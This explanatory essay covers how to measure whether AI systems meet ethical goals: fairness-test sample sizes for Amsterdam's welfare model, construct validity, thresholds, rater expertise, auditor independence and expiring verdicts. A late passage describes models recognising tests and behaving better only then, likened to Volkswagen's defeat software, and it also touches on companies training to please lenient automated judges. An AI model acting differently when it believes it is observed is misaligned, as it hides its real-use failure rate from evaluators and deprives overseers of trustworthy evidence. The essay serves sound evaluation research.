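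In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts rated 37 requirements that a tool had drafted for two open-source systems. On most questions, a requirement passed if at least three experts gave it 4 or 5. This rule gives the same result for a 5–0 vote as for a 3–2 vote, so the paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha and the share of expert pairs on the same side of the threshold. Of the ten possible pairs, all ten agree after a unanimous vote, six after a 4–1 vote, and four after a 3–2 vote.

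A useful record of dissent gives each position, the evidence for it, what might settle the matter and how the organisation responded. When experts disagree about values, someone with the authority to decide should do so openly and give reasons. The care robot's designers did not do this in the dispute over consent. Tokas and colleagues also suggest that assessors state their confidence and assumptions, so that readers can tell a firm objection from a guess.

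People affected by a system must take part in the review if it will decide what counts as harm, who should bear it, or whether to use the system at all. Experts can check on their own whether a link works, but they need affected people to judge whether a rejected applicant would dare to use it. Vetter and colleagues include representatives of affected people in their list of roles but do not reserve a place for them on their example team.

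Affected people and their advocates may also raise concerns that a planned test would not measure. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients in Amsterdam, said in the Pulitzer Center article that a system like Smart Check could let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". He worried that mistakes would become harder to correct, which equal error rates would not prevent. Amsterdam's Participation Council influenced the choice of variables but stopped taking part after six months, still opposed to the experiment. Organisations should consult such groups while abandoning the project is still an option, and report the groups' verdict separately from the experts'.

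### How many people a fairness test needs

Suppose a city wants to be able to detect that a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 12% of another. It tests at the 5% level, so if the true rates were equal, it would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

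n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,830 people per group.

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Even split equally, that is about 800 per group, which would have given the city only about a 25% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The gap is close to the 22% relative difference the city reported between women and men. At the pilot's pace, reaching 3,830 per group would have taken more than 14 months. The project team wanted 12 more months, which would have been just enough when added to the pilot if the model had stayed unchanged. But the team wanted the time partly to refine the model.

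Small changes to the plan have large effects on the numbers:

| Plan | Total number of people |
|---|---|
| 10% against 12%, equal groups | 7,700 |
| 10% against 15%, equal groups | 1,400 |
| 10% against 11%, equal groups | 29,500 |
| 10% against 12%, with the more often flagged group making up a fifth of the total | 12,600 |
| 10% against 12%, equal groups, tested for eight characteristics | 12,500 |

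The last row accounts for the risk of false alarms across eight tests. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. The city would therefore divide the 5% by eight, and would need more people to keep the same power. If the 10% and 12% were false positive rates, it would need even more applicants, because those worth investigating would not count toward those rates.

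A short pilot that finds no significant difference has therefore not shown that a model treats groups equally. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 10% of 800 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would still be about 2.9 percentage points either way. A pilot of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful flag rates of 10% and about 14.6%, so it can reveal severe bias. To find smaller gaps, the city would have to keep measuring after the pilot and set a limit in advance at which it would stop using the model. Smaller cities may never collect enough applications on their own, but several that use the same model could pool their results if they define a wrongful flag the same way.

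## Why it is hard to judge whether an ethical goal was met

A city with enough applicants can measure precisely how often its model wrongly flags people in each group and still misjudge whether the model is fair. This error rate may be a poor measure of fairness, people may not have agreed how small the gap between groups must be, and they may dispute who should decide. Those who run or review the system may want a good result, and the system may change after the test. Better study design can reduce these problems but doesn't remove them.

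### Whether the measure captures the concept

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to this problem. Fairness, like intelligence or social status, is a construct, meaning nobody can observe it directly. Evaluators have to infer it from what they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong.

Even measuring height involves assumptions. If h is a person's true height and εₙ is the error in the nth reading, the reading is:

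ĥₙ = h + εₙ

When the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true value, h. If the readings were heights that people report on dating sites, where men exaggerate more than women, more data would make the average more precise but would not correct for the exaggeration.

A wrong assumption of this kind caused harm in US health care. Many models that select patients for extra care predict each patient's future costs and treat these as a measure of need. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the models underestimated the needs of Black patients, even if the cost predictions were accurate. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

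Jacobs and Wallach describe seven tests of construct validity:

| Test | Question | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | A re-offending score relies on arrests, which include false arrests and omit undetected crimes |
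| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents got a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Predicted costs partly reflected access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
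| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers know about the concept? | Income as a measure of status fits the link between status and health, except for groups such as wealthy students |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | School districts used unreliable scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs |

Content validity also depends on how a measure combines its parts. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes scoring AI agents from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. Human control and harm avoidance each count for 25% of the total, honesty for 20%, and privacy and traceability for 15% each. An agent with a zero for privacy and full marks everywhere else would score 8.5 out of 10, because high scores on other dimensions can offset the privacy failure. The Carnegie Mellon assurance method doesn't allow this, because its overall grade is the lowest grade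 of any stage. Collecting more data would not show whether good results in one area should offset a failure in another.

Fairness is harder to measure than health needs because people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, though it seemed to be about formulas. Presenting the choice between predictive parity and equal error rates as a mathematical one makes it harder for defendants to take part. These measures also leave out questions that matter to lawyers and philosophers, such as whether a procedure is just or whether past injustice calls for a remedy.

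An evaluator can choose one understanding of fairness and test the measure against it. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend debating what a concept means in observable terms before debating how to measure it. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, a team might list patterns such as comparing people to animals. Disabled people could then point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". This is good advice because it lets people object before the technical work begins. But a system that is fair under the chosen understanding may still be unfair under another.

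Many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, lack even this preparation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity.

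In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable, and compared how those 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked them quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

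These results do not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Bias may take several unrelated forms, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which can raise scores on many tests at once. Checking convergent validity properly requires a measure already known to be valid, and ethics evaluation has few.

### How much is enough

Even a valid measure needs a threshold, which may come from law, from comparison with current practice, or from negotiation.

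In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference counts as evidence of adverse impact. A legal threshold like this is public and applies to every employer, but it can treat very different amounts of harm as equal. An employer just meets the rule by selecting 8% of women and 10% of men, or 40% of women and 50% of men. If women were selected at the same rate as men, 20 more of every 1,000 women would be selected in the first case and 100 more in the second. The rule also does not account for whether the rejected women were qualified. Martin and colleagues point out that some ethical matters do not belong in law, so compliance cannot settle every ethical question.

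Comparing a new system with current practice, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers, can show whether the system is an improvement. This is useful because an organisation has to choose between real options, but it takes the existing level of harm as the standard. If caseworkers wrongly flag 20% of women and 10% of men, a model that wrongly flags 19% and 10% is better but may still be unacceptable.

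Negotiation can take account of local priorities, such as how much missed grass Fryslân would accept. The outcome depends on who takes part and what they can refuse. Amsterdam's Participation Council could influence the model's variables but not stop the experiment, and people who might later apply for welfare had no direct say.

Safety engineers can reply that they have set limits on acceptable risk for decades. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests that a model passed or failed. They recommend combining likelihood with severity, as engineers do. One of their formulas estimates how often a model answers harmful requests in real use:

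exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

The table applies it to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. (For the last two rows, the paper's published results do not follow from its formula, so the results here are recalculated.)

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
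| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

All four would meet a requirement to refuse 80% of harmful requests, although exposure differs by a factor of about 800. A threshold also has to reflect severity, because one set of instructions for self-harm may matter more than many sexually explicit stories.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In their own test of chatbots' replies to teenagers, Yu and colleagues had experts assign the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to four levels of severity, so ten cases at the second level count as much as one at the highest. Experts can state this weighting openly so that others can challenge it, but no measurement could confirm it.

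The same test shows why it is hard to decide whether a limit should apply to the failure rate or to total harm. Two chatbots each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving suicide attempts, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for one of them, mainly because far more teenagers use it. A limit on the failure rate would allow a popular product to do more harm in total, while a limit on total harm would require it to fail less often than a product with fewer users.

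### Whose judgement counts

Ethicists can expose inconsistent reasoning and conflicts between values, but that does not entitle them to choose other people's values. Domain experts know more about likely consequences. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Affected people bear the harm and may notice harms that others miss. The public has a democratic claim to decide how institutions treat its members, though a majority can overlook a minority's interests.

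The choice matters because these groups reach different verdicts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters and 94 US adults assess a chatbot's replies to people in distress. One behaviour they assessed was endorsement, which meant agreeing with the user's view of what had caused a problem or who was to blame. By majority vote, the lay raters recognised only 18 of 30 instances that both trained raters had identified. The lay raters also found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies generally contained more endorsement and fewer alternative views.

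This supports using trained raters to detect endorsement, although they agreed with each other only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.40). It does not show that they should decide when endorsement is wrong. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate. The lay raters were also judging support offered to other people, not to themselves.

Outsiders can misjudge harm in either direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Correcting every group's ratings for outsider leniency would therefore make some results worse. *DisaBench* (2026) used disabled annotators partly because earlier research had found that AI models underestimate harm compared with disabled raters.

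*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated AI-generated moral advice above advice from professional ethicists. Developers can learn from such ratings what people prefer, but people can like a reply without noticing an important feature of it, as the lay raters did in Chi and colleagues' study.

Members of one profession can disagree just as deeply. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* differed in how strictly they rated the same replies because they had different priorities: avoiding direct harm, encouraging people to seek help, and respecting cultural context.

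A sensible response is to give each question to the people best placed to answer it. Affected people could help define harm, trained raters could look for it, and an accountable public body could decide how much is acceptable. Wallach and colleagues' separation of the two debates makes this easier. But people may disagree about what kind of question they face, and how they classify it largely determines who gets to answer it. For example, whether a chatbot must keep reminding users that it is not a professional could be a clinical question or a question about honesty.

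### Targets and lenient reviewers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses value when it becomes a target. US school districts used pupils' test results to score teachers, whose jobs were sometimes at stake. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test.

AI developers face a similar temptation to raise scores without fixing the underlying problem. Because BBQ accuracy partly reflects reasoning, a company could improve its reported result on bias simply by training a model that reasons better. The automated judge in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early test of chatbot safety, rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, while clinicians gave that rating to 46%. The judge never used the rating "actively damaging", which clinicians gave 7% of the time. A company that trained its chatbot to score well with this judge could have achieved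 near-perfect results without fixing serious faults. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), narrower questions and a more structured form brought later judges' ratings much closer to those of clinicians.

Combining measures that reward opposite behaviour makes them harder to exploit. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, so a company that reports both results gains little by making its model refuse everything. Evaluators can also keep test questions secret and replace them regularly. But affected people cannot challenge questions they have not seen, and replacing questions makes it harder to compare results over time.

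Reviewers can also weaken an evaluation. If the organisation under review chooses and pays them, they may lose future work if they judge it harshly. Some of the external AI auditors interviewed in 2022 hoped that one job would lead to another.

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from environmental auditing. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by other people. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

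If an industry fund paid AI auditors, they would probably feel less pressure to be lenient. Their verdicts would still be harder to check than emissions measurements, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again, while two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an explanation is adequate. This makes a lenient verdict difficult to distinguish from a sincere one. Independent reviewers would also still need the company's cooperation to see its data and interview its staff.

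### Verdicts that expire

An evaluation covers a particular system in a particular setting, and both can change. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair in tests on past applications but showed bias in the opposite direction when the city used it on new ones.

Chi and colleagues found that a short instruction to act as a close friend increased a model's endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations compared with no special instructions, while a short instruction to act as a therapist reduced it by 0.10. A company that builds a companion app on an approved model could therefore add two sentences of instructions and change the behaviour that reviewers had approved.

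Good agreement among experts about one chatbot is weak evidence that they would agree about another. The three psychiatrists disagreed by different amounts, and about different qualities, depending on which of four models had written the replies.

Evaluators can partly address this problem by limiting their verdict to a named version and use, and repeating the test after any change. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, the date of access, the instructions used and the version of any automated judge. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns among models released before and after October 2024, which suggests that knowledge of a test's weaknesses can stay useful after its results for any one model are out of date. But users and their circumstances can change without any update to prompt a new test, and harm can occur before monitoring detects it.

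A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only there. An AI model can do this without anyone programming it to. Testers have found that recent models' written reasoning often includes statements that a situation looks like a test, and that some models behave better in those cases.

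Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of situations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, less than a third of the 5% rate in real use.

More realistic tests and monitoring of real use would narrow this gap. Evaluators can also separately examine cases where a model's output mentions being tested. But a model may detect a test without any sign of this in its output, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that the model would behave the same way in real use.

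### Whether ethical success can be measured at all

Sceptics conclude that people can argue that a system is ethical but cannot measure whether it is. *The Benchmark Trap* calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because evidence for their validity is missing. A broader version of this view is that, even with perfect data on errors and harm, someone would still have to argue that the remaining harm was acceptable and that the right people had decided so.

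Martin and colleagues view measurement more favourably. They consider it especially important to monitor and measure whether AI systems meet ethical requirements, because the systems probably cannot bear moral responsibility as people do. Wallach and colleagues also reject the excuse that flawed evaluations "kind of work", but they propose measuring more carefully rather than stopping.

Sceptics are right that a score alone cannot show that an ethical goal was met. Jacobs and Wallach themselves treat validity as a matter of degree, which people have to support with reasoning. But when people argue without measurements, whoever controls the information has an advantage. Before its pilot, Amsterdam could have defended its welfare model by citing years of careful work and several approvals. A count of wrongful flags, though open to dispute, gave the city a reason to stop.

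Measures are more useful for challenging a claim of ethical success than for proving one. If a city uses a model to score applicants, a large gap between groups in wrongful flags counts against the model on many understandings of fairness. But even if the gap is small, the city may still have been wrong to score applicants at all.
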